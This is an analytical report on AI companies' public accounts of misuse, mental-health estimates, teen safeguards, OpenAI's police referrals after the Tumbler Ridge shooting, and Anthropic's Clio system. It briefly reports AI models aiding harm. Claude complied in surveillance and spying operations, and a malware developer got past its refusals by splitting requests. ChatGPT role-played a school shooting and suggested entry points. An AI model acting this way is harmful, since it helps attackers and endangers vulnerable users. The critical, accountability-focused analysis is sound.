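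The way researchers classify attacks can hide changes in how attackers work. Guru and colleagues fitted all 13,873 actions they observed into existing ATT&CK categories. They gave the maximum risk score of 100 to a spying campaign that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers each used. The campaign stood out because Claude Code carried out one stage of the attack after another with little human direction, and ATT&CK had no category for that.

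### What the investigators can't see

Like ban counts, threat reports leave out abuse that went undetected. Anthropic admits that in one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. The platform used by the chikungunya researchers sent its requests through a service that kept no record of their content.

It is also hard to tell how much difference AI made. Anthropic judges this by the speed, scale and depth of an operation but, unlike an uplift study, has no comparison group. Some of its judgements are still easy to accept. For example, the operator targeting Uyghurs in Syria spoke no Arabic but used Claude to hold recruitment conversations in Syrian dialect. In a bird flu case, by contrast, Anthropic thought its weaker models had provided mostly clerical help.

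A ban stops people from using one company's models, but they can often switch to another's. The Malian interception system runs on local models, so banning its builder did not affect it. The developer of the virologists' platform regained access to Claude within days and began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. *Operation "Stop News"* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a Russian group OpenAI had already exposed was using other companies' tools to make videos.

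In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) called threat reports a "brief window". He expected them to become much less useful because, within a year, attackers would run their own models, out of the companies' sight. Some have done so, including the Chinese police user, who described running DeepSeek and Qwen locally. But more than a year after the prediction, Anthropic was still finding spies and propagandists on Claude. The published cases can't show how far Schneier was right, because nobody knows how many others have moved to local models.

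### Which cases companies publish

The main argument for publishing is that other people can act on the information. Anthropic's report includes web addresses, account names and descriptions of tactics that other companies can search for. Anthropic shared such details about the dating apps privately with Apple and Google, but publication also reaches journalists, small firms and possible victims. For example, OpenAI's warning about fake law firms that promised to recover money lost to fraud is most useful to the people the scammers are contacting.

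The published cases are a poor guide to ordinary abuse, though. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel ones, and in August 2025 it described its investigators' work as finding "sophisticated real world cases" (Anthropic, 2025). In most of the cyber operations in the September report, AI carried out or coordinated attacks. Of the 832 accounts, only 54 used Claude to move from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The two sets of cases cover different periods, but much of the contrast probably comes from choosing the most striking cases. The reports also don't cover lone users who threaten violence, whom a company may instead refer to the police.

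Companies may also choose cases that suit their interests. OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes Chinese accounts that posted about data centres raising Americans' electricity bills. OpenAI needs more data centres, and local opposition to them was growing. TechSpot points out that electricity prices had risen near data centres, and that a sceptic would expect OpenAI to portray the opposition as a Chinese campaign. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) notes that the findings echoed recent rhetoric from others in the technology industry.

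OpenAI was careful about the facts. It called the debate legitimate, rated the activity as Category One and found no sign that the posts had spread. Its emphasis is easier to criticise, because it made a campaign with almost no audience the subject of a separate report, while Anthropic gave its own Category One case, in Kenya, a few paragraphs among nine influence operations. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) expected the findings to fuel claims of foreign meddling in the debate.

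Anthropic's reports also serve its interests. In the distillation cases, it accuses competitors of copying its product, and it uses the biology cases to argue for vetting customers, which it was already doing. But it published details that make it look bad. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but did less well when the developer split the work into smaller pieces. On the dating apps, Claude stayed in character even when users disclosed serious illness.

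The National (2026) quotes a user on X who complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". This is largely true of the biology cases, because Anthropic withheld nearly everything an outsider would need to check them. It is less true of the influence operations, since Anthropic named many of the fake news sites and accounts, which researchers can look for.

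## OpenAI's estimates of mental-health distress among ChatGPT users

Outside researchers can't see users' private conversations with ChatGPT, so the public depends on OpenAI's own estimates of how many users show signs of a mental-health crisis. The company published these estimates on 27 October 2025. Two months earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him.

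### The weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three kinds of distress. The table gives OpenAI's percentages and converts the shares of users into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
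| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (broader definition) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding the rows together would count some people twice, because a user can show more than one sign.

For each kind of distress, OpenAI wrote a guide (which it calls a taxonomy) describing what such conversations look like and how the model should respond. Outside experts reviewed the definitions. The guide for psychosis and mania also covers milder signs, such as isolated delusions, but the 0.07% estimate counts only possible emergencies. Depression has no category of its own because OpenAI thought its work on suicide already covered the most acute cases. Attachment counts as a concern when it seems to come at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, so someone who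 simply enjoys chatting with ChatGPT should not be in the 0.15%.

The two suicide percentages have different definitions. The share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* treats the two percentages as if they measured the same thing. It also describes the 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania as turning to ChatGPT for mental-health help, but some may be using it for other reasons, such as asking about a business plan during a manic episode.

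These figures don't count diagnoses or show whether ChatGPT made anyone better or worse. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* mentions for comparison that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is far above OpenAI's 0.15%, but it covers a whole year and includes thoughts that people never told anyone about, so the comparison can't show whether ChatGPT's users are at higher or lower risk than other people.

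### Counting something rare

OpenAI warned that because conversations showing mental-health distress are rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimates a lot. It also accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases.

If 0.15% of 800 million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would correctly flag about 1.08 million of those 1.2 million people. It would also wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, or about 8 million people. In total, it would flag 1.13% of users, and only about 12% of those flags would be correct. The sensitivity and specificity used here are illustrative, because OpenAI has not published either figure for its own detector.

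A company that knows its detector's error rates can work back from the flags to the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01133 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), which comes to 0.15%, as it should.

A small error in the assumed specificity changes the corrected estimate a lot. If the real specificity is 98.9% but the company believes it is 99%, the detector will flag 1.23% of users and the formula will give about 0.26%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point therefore adds about 900,000 people to the estimate. The same error in the other direction would give 0.04%, or about 300,000 people. An error in sensitivity matters much less. If sensitivity were really 80% and the company believed it was 90%, the estimate would only fall to 0.13%.

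Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would mean checking about 38,000 users who show no signs of suicidal planning. It would take less work to have clinicians read a random sample of the flagged conversations. If they read 1,000 and judged 12% of the flags correct, the company could multiply the flagged rate by 12% and divide by the sensitivity, which it would still need to estimate separately. The result would again be 0.15%, with a margin of error from sampling of about 0.025 percentage points.

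OpenAI doesn't say which method it used, or whether it corrected its figures at all. If the published 0.15% is the uncorrected share of users flagged, OpenAI's detector must be much more specific than the one in the example, which would flag 1% of users even if nobody were at risk. An uncorrected figure could still be too high because of false alarms, or too low because of missed cases.

### What the clinicians judged

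OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them, including psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors, helped with this work by writing ideal answers, rating responses for safety or giving advice.

Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses from the updated GPT-5 and older models. Pairs of experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. OpenAI calls this "fair" reliability, but it isn't especially high, since random yes-or-no ratings would match half the time. These percentages also don't directly measure the reliability of the prevalence estimates, because the experts were judging ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI published no figure for how often clinicians agree that a user is showing signs of psychosis or suicidal intent. If clinicians often disagree, a detector's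 error rate can't be known precisely.

The next table shows the clinicians' results alongside those of OpenAI's automated tests, which used more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. A response counts as compliant if it follows OpenAI's own guide.

| Area | August 2025 model, compliant | October 2025 model, compliant | Fall in undesired answers since GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
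| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models graded its tests, which OpenAI built around cases its existing models were handling badly. Such tests are useful for finding faults, but they exaggerate progress. A model will score poorly on questions chosen because similar models failed them, and almost any different model will score better. The August model's 27% score therefore doesn't mean that it mishandled three-quarters of real conversations about delusions, and OpenAI warns against reading it that way.

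The clinicians found smaller improvements than the automated tests did. On psychosis and mania, the failure rate measured by the automated grader fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while clinicians found 39% fewer undesired answers. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the clinicians used the older GPT-4o as their baseline. But the areas also ranked differently, with suicide and self-harm improving most according to the clinicians and least according to the automated tests. OpenAI could have cleared up these differences by having clinicians grade the August model too.

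OpenAI also estimated that answers falling short of its guides became 65% to 80% less common in real use. It did not publish the rates before and after, so outsiders cannot calculate how many people still received such answers.

### "Prove it"

Two weeks before the estimates came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had mitigated ChatGPT's mental-health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults. Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, objected in an essay for the New York Times. Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* quotes his challenge to "prove it" and his argument that people deserve "more than just a company's word".

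Adler saw the estimates as a small step, but pointed out that OpenAI had given no earlier figures to compare them with. According to *Moral hazard*, a reprint in DT Next, Adler wanted regular reports on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems.

A series of estimates would let OpenAI measure a rise or fall fairly well even if it was unsure of the level. In the example above, a small mistake about specificity nearly doubled the estimate, but if the company makes the same mistake every quarter, it largely cancels out when one quarter is compared with the next. OpenAI would have to run the same detector on each period, but it has warned that its methods will change and that later figures may not be comparable. It could get round this by also running each new detector on a sample of older conversations.

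Even a reliable series would only partly answer Adler, because the share of users in distress depends on who uses ChatGPT as well as on how it behaves. To judge the model, outsiders would also need to know how often it responded badly to people in distress, based on clinicians' grades of a random sample of real conversations. To check the prevalence estimates, they would need the detector's error rates, the sample size, and the instructions given to reviewers. OpenAI could publish all of that without revealing anyone's messages. The conversations are too private to release, but independent clinicians could grade a sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish their totals.

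Platformer hoped for updated figures within six months or a year, but OpenAI does not appear to have repeated the estimates. In May 2026 OpenAI described new work on recognising risks that become clear only gradually over a conversation, but it reported results only from internal tests of the model.

### Teenagers' use of ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, from 7 October 2026, was the company's first report on teenage use. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, teenagers spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and less than 2% chatted for more than three hours without stopping.

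These figures measure time, which OpenAI can log exactly, so they avoid the problems of a detector, but they reveal little about distress. An average of 15 minutes could include a small group of very heavy users, and 2% of every ten million teenagers on ChatGPT would be 200,000. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) adds that more than 80% of those with such long sessions had made at least one learning-related request. A single homework question would count, whatever the rest of the three hours was about.

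OpenAI also reported that teenagers paused or left within five minutes of a break reminder in nearly half of the conversations where one appeared. The reminders appear after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Many people would stop around then anyway. OpenAI could measure the reminders' effect by withholding them from a random group of users and comparing that group with users who receive them.

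### Testing the alerts to parents

On the same day, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published a test of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that OpenAI had launched on 18 August for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert if the child seems to be in danger. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product an "unacceptable risk". Testers ran the same set of prompts before and after the launch, more than 4,000 in all.

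Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, for up to an hour each. No parent account received an alert during those sessions. The testers received four alerts elsewhere in their testing, all from accounts with longer histories.

OpenAI replied that alerts only work once accounts have been linked for three hours, and that most of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. The number of those accounts matters, but even a few would be informative. If alerts normally reached parents 90% of the time, they would fail on both of two accounts only 1% of the time, unless a fault affected all accounts. OpenAI mentioned a possible technical fault, according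 to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

Common Sense Media suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. The four alerts alone can't establish this, because accounts with weeks of history had presumably also been linked for more than three hours. The lack of alerts from new accounts that were past the three hours is better evidence. The difference matters to families because a system that waits for a history to build up could miss a teenager who mentions suicide for the first time, while a delay after linking happens only once.

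A detector like the one in the earlier example would produce more than seven false alarms for every correct alert, and each false alarm would tell a parent that their child might be suicidal. OpenAI's employees therefore review every flag before anyone contacts a parent, and the company aims to do so within an hour. Review reduces false alarms, but it can't catch cases the detector missed.

Common Sense Media also tested whether ChatGPT told teenagers where to get help. Three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis response. ChatGPT gave a hotline number for 33% of those before the launch and 23% after it, and mentions of a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%. If the testers counted each prompt once, the drop in how often ChatGPT gave a hotline number is probably real, but with only 201 prompts, the true drop could be much smaller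 or larger than ten points. Some protections worked, including ChatGPT's refusal to engage in explicit sexual roleplay.

OpenAI countered that its data showed more hotline information reaching under-18s over the period, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*. Both findings could be true, because the number of hotline messages can rise as more teenagers use ChatGPT or raise difficult subjects, even if the share of crises that get one falls. Common Sense Media could calculate a share because it wrote the prompts and had psychiatrists judge them, but its prompts may not resemble what teenagers write.

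The testers also registered some accounts as adults and told ChatGPT they were 13. Over many days, none of those accounts switched to the teenage version. Teenagers whom OpenAI mistakes for adults don't get the protections, and they are probably missing from its figures on teenage use. According to CNA, OpenAI said on 30 October that it had strengthened its age prediction as part of changes aimed mainly at preventing violence against other people.

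Common Sense Media has competing interests. The OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute that ran the test, but Common Sense Media also sponsored Adam's Law, a California law named after Adam Raine that will require crisis referrals and parental alerts from July 2027. OpenAI also endorsed the law. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, wants OpenAI to share company data with outside researchers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). The most useful data on the alerts would be when each test account was linked, flagged and reviewed, because those times would show whether the testers had not waited long enough.

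## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and OpenAI's referrals to police

OpenAI may alert a parent when a teenager seems to be in danger of suicide, or the police when a user seems likely to attack other people. Referring a user to the police is the company's own decision, unlike responding to a subpoena or warrant. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user over conversations about violence but decided not to refer them to the police. The following February, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia.

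### From the ban to the shooting

OpenAI gave its main account of the case in a letter of 26 February 2026 from Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected the account and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account for breaking the rules. It did not tell the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which its standard for referrals required.

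The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Mint. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which also cites the Journal.

Van Rootselaar also had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it did not detect the second account. The company found it only after the shooter's name became public.

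On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Police had visited the family's home several times before because of mental-health concerns.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. According to the provincial government, as reported in Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026), one of its representatives met OpenAI on 11 February to discuss a possible Canadian office, at a meeting arranged weeks earlier. The next day, OpenAI asked the province for an RCMP contact but did not mention that it might have evidence about the shooting.

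The public learned of the June decision on 20 February, when the Wall Street Journal reported it and OpenAI confirmed it. Federal ministers called the company to Ottawa and were "disappointed" by the meeting. O'Leary's letter followed two days later. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points out that OpenAI's long statement on preventing violence, published a few days after the apology, did not mention Tumbler Ridge.

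### Where the process failed

That statement, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), describes how a conversation can lead to a referral to police. The table lists the steps alongside what happened in this case.

| Step | What should happen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Detector threshold | Automated systems flag activity that may break the rules or signal harm | The system flagged the first account |
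| Human review | Trained staff read the conversation in context and pass serious cases to investigators | Staff reviewed the account, and OpenAI banned it |
| Referral standard | OpenAI tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others | OpenAI decided that the case fell short |
| Detection of returning users | OpenAI finds and closes a banned person's other accounts | OpenAI missed the second account |

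For the first account, the process failed at the referral standard, whichever side is right about the human review. British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that the reviewers judged the user a credible risk and recommended a referral, and that OpenAI's leaders rejected the recommendation by applying a "higher threshold", according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. If that is true, the reviewers recognised the danger, but the standard, or the leaders' reading of it, prevented a warning. If OpenAI is right that the conversations showed no credible and imminent planning, they did not contain the evidence the standard required.

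The word "imminent" was a particular problem, because even a reviewer who knew in June that the attack would come the following February could hardly have called it imminent.

The system for catching returning users failed to catch the second account. O'Leary doesn't say whether the violence detector ever flagged that account. If the user kept describing violence there and the detector didn't flag it, the first step failed too. OpenAI promised in the letter to reassess its detector thresholds periodically, but that doesn't show that the thresholds were at fault here.

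Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports some figures that OpenAI's lawyers have since released on the shooter's use of ChatGPT. The shooter sent an average of about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025 and about three a day from November. None of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The figures cover months after the June ban, so they must include the second account. The lawyers cite the lack of any mention of the school in OpenAI's defence, but it also shows how a standard that requires a named target can miss an attack.

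OpenAI's failure to notice the second account mattered more because it had banned the user's first account without referring her to the police. The police still didn't know about the conversations, and OpenAI could keep track of her only if it noticed that she had returned.

### The change in the referral standard

When the case became public, OpenAI said its standard for referring a user to police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases.

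OpenAI kept the words "imminent and credible" in its April statement, but a conversation no longer has to contain the outline of a plan to meet that standard. Reviewers can now judge the risk from everything else the user has written.

O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June account if it discovered it today. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI has not published the detailed criteria its investigators use. The judgement is also easy to make now that the user is known to have killed eight people. A better test would be to mix the June conversations with similar ones from users who never hurt anyone, and give them all to reviewers who didn't know what happened next.

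OpenAI has also not given a date for the change. O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months" before her letter, and Global News asked when the new criteria took effect but got no answer (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). The date matters because, if OpenAI adopted the criteria before the shooting, it could have used them to review its recent bans for violence, and by its own account it would then have referred this user to police. O'Leary doesn't mention any such review.

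### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to the Wall Street Journal report relayed by Mint. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, about 27 times the top of the earlier range. User growth can explain only a little of the increase, since ChatGPT already had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. The looser standard probably explains much of it, but better detection may have contributed, and the newspaper's unnamed sources may have counted referrals differently from OpenAI.

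Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the announcement gave no breakdown by country, type of threat or outcome. To interpret the figure, readers would also need to know how many accounts OpenAI's systems flagged and how many its staff reviewed. For example, 200 referrals would mean that half the reviewed accounts met OpenAI's standard for referral if staff had reviewed 400, but almost none did if they had reviewed 400,000.

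The most important missing number is how many of the 200 the police found to be real threats. As with suicidal planning, most flags are probably false alarms, so the reviewers' accuracy matters a great deal. The police can't always say whether a threat was real, because a visit that calms somebody down may leave no crime to record. But they could tell OpenAI whether they closed a case without action, arranged mental-health care or brought charges, and OpenAI could publish the totals.

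None of these numbers would reveal the people OpenAI should have referred to police but didn't. The company could find some of them by searching its records for the names of people charged with serious attacks, much as it found the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account. It could then report how many of these people it had flagged before the attacks but decided not to refer.

OpenAI already publishes more detail about government requests than about its own referrals to police, including figures that show how often it said no. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 requests for content and disclosed data in 62 of those cases. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in one. OpenAI lists 146 requests for content for the first half of 2026. In the following three months, it contacted police on its own initiative more times than governments had requested content in those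 six months.

Rijo describes two news stories that OpenAI linked to as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

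If those dates are right, his detention began around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter started, and the case isn't one of the 200. The case is also unresolved, and the man's lawyer denies his guilt and says that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's side of the conversation. ChatGPT's replies could matter a lot because they might show that he was writing fiction or that the model had encouraged him.

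OpenAI has promised to publish more in a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one that covers July to December 2026. The report will explain how OpenAI detects and responds to threats, and include anonymised examples and "relevant data", though OpenAI has not said which data. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the October post also had no figures for banned accounts or ended chats. A report with another referral total and a few successful cases would satisfy the promise as OpenAI worded it, but readers still couldn't tell how often a referral was justified.

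### Whether to warn the police

OpenAI's staff disagreed in the summer of 2025 about when to refer users to police. Mint describes a meeting at which employees from several departments reviewed about ten cases to settle the criteria. Investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often. The legal team, reportedly echoing Altman's views, wanted to give users more privacy. The company also argued that unannounced police visits can distress a young person and their family.

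In one of the cases, a teenager in Texas came home from school and had ChatGPT role-play shooting his teachers and classmates. He uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself with a gun. ChatGPT played along for hours and suggested where to enter the building. OpenAI did not report him to the police, although it had reported a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. The Texas teenager had identified a target and shown a weapon, so OpenAI apparently gave a lot of weight to whether a user was planning or fantasising.

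As far as OpenAI's employees know, he has not attacked anyone. That doesn't prove silence was the right choice, just as the deaths in Tumbler Ridge don't prove that every similar user is dangerous. The investigators had to decide without knowing how either case would end. A photograph of a gun together with a map of the school seems a strong enough reason for somebody outside the company to check.

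British Columbia argues for a duty to warn in its lawsuit. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," it says, as quoted in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. The province also rejects privacy as an excuse. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI had the user's name, email address and approximate location, and that its June 2025 privacy policy for users outside the EU and the United States allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. OpenAI could therefore have called the police without breaking this policy, though the policy did not require it to.

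It is much harder to say whether a call would have prevented the shooting. The police already knew the household. Learning of the conversations might have changed how they judged the risk, or it might have led to another visit like the earlier ones. The RCMP investigation was still open in late September, and British Columbia's coroners service has announced an inquest, according to Narcity's *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*. Officers could be asked at the inquest what they would have done with a warning.

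Mistaken referrals also do harm. The police can detain people, so passing a conversation to them is more serious for the user than having an OpenAI employee read it. If one in ten of the 200 referrals concerned a real threat, the police would have looked into about 180 harmless people in three months. Many people would accept that to stop 20 attacks, particularly if most of the 180 got only a phone call, but fewer would if armed police went to teenagers' homes. People with violent thoughts might also stop mentioning them to a chatbot that could have steered them towards help.

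OpenAI can also respond to violent content without calling the police. In July 2026 it began notifying parents when it deactivates a teenager's linked account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny. CNA reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end chats with users who fixate on violence, and that OpenAI may pause their accounts after several such chats. Van Rootselaar's family could not have received a parental notification in June 2025, because OpenAI did not introduce parental controls until that autumn. Notifying parents is also a poor substitute for a police referral when family members may be among the victims.

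The sociologist Laura Huey told Global News that companies face competing pressures over whether to alert the authorities, and that society relies on them heavily because the police can't keep up with the technology. She added that they are commercial businesses with assets to protect. Before the shooting, a referral carried the commercial risk of angering users who cared about privacy. OpenAI now faces dozens of lawsuits for not alerting the police, which gives it a commercial reason to refer doubtful cases and leave the police to assess them.

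### The lawsuits

Families of the victims had filed seven lawsuits by the time Mint wrote about the staff meeting. Survivors and witnesses filed another 30 in September, after OpenAI withdrew from mediation, according to British Columbia's premier in The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province and the local school district sued later that month, seeking safety changes to ChatGPT and compensation, including the cost of a new school. By November there were 41 suits before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in the federal court for northern California.

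OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss all the lawsuits. According to Infobae, it argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers conversations with a chatbot. OpenAI also argues that the law on defective products doesn't apply to ChatGPT because it is an online service, and that the company had no duty to warn the police. One victim's husband had cited the duty that California law places on psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients may harm. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

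That is true, but it doesn't settle whether a company should have a similar duty once its own staff have read a user's conversations and discussed calling the police. The court may never rule on that question, because OpenAI has also asked to have the case heard in British Columbia. Corley is due to hear that request on 17 December.

On 3 December, Corley ordered the release of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, as CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. OpenAI had wanted to keep them sealed, citing Canadian privacy law and the police investigation. Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing advice on making explosives or other weapons.

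The record contains more than 29,000 messages. It should show what OpenAI's reviewers could have read in June 2025 and whether the second account contained anything a detector should have flagged. It will also show ChatGPT's replies, which Corley described as a central issue because the user had identified herself as a minor with mental-health problems and ChatGPT allegedly went along with requests for violent sexualised fantasies.

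### Canada's proposed law

On 10 June 2026, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, on the safety of social media and chatbots. Chatbot services covered by the bill would have to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to hurt others, and direct them to immediate human support. A new regulator would issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. British Columbia has also asked for changes to the Criminal Code so that prosecutors can hold AI companies responsible for crimes arising from their products.

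Opponents worry about what companies would do to avoid the penalties, which can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, or 5% for offences. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the bill would turn chatbot companies into intermediaries between users and the police. The worry is reasonable, because a company that expects a fine for missing a threat but not for raising a false alarm will report too much. Clear guidelines could reduce the problem if they also described cases that companies should not refer.

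The bill is not yet law and must still pass further stages in both the House and the Senate. A House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses on 19 November, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). On 1 December, Marc Miller, the minister responsible, told reporters he was open to "reasonable" amendments, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*.

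The bill would also require companies to publish some information that OpenAI has so far left out. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026), companies would have to describe their procedures for alerting the police to serious risks and disclose how often they do so. Canadians would then have a regular count of referrals. Parliament could make this count much more informative by also requiring companies to report how many accounts they review and, where the police supply it, the outcome of each referral.

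## Usage studies as evidence of societal impact: Anthropic's Economic Index and OpenAI's ChatGPT study

Usage studies describe what hundreds of millions of people do with ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI's police referrals concern a few hundred. Anthropic publishes similar usage studies of Claude. Both companies present this work as evidence of how AI is changing jobs and the economy. The data show what people ask for, which is only the first step towards knowing how the answers affect them.

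### How Clio works

Anthropic's staff could not read millions of conversations, and few users would want them to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-step system in which Claude reads the conversations and analysts see only summaries of large groups of them.

1. Claude answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
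2. Clio turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm (k-means) groups the conversations whose numbers are close together. There can be thousands of groups.
3. Clio drops groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining group from a sample of its summaries. A model then checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.
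5. Claude arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen broad categories and work down.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside paper on extracting private information from this kind of summary, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum size for keeping a group.

Tamkin and colleagues demonstrate the process on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics chip while fine-tuning a language model. Clio filed this under guidance on developing language models, then under machine learning, and finally under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A question about metaphysics ended up in the same top category. A company that published only the top level would tell readers very little.

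To test Clio, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, so they knew each conversation's topic in advance. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a second set of harmful requests. Staff also checked 200 real conversations and found 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the mistakes were in long conversations that covered several topics, where Claude left some topics out of the summary.

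Clio would probably score below 94% on real conversations. Claude generated each test conversation from a single topic, and the researchers gave Clio the 20 correct categories to choose from. With real data, Clio has to create its own categories. When it did that on the same test set, the results were mostly sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under a heading that also covered troubleshooting technology.

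Clio protects privacy well by Anthropic's own measure. An automated auditor found identifying information in about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. But dropping small groups to protect privacy also removes rare uses from the results, however serious they are. For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without that step and can trace the results to individual accounts. This is how it found a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, even though no single conversation broke the rules.

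### The Economic Index

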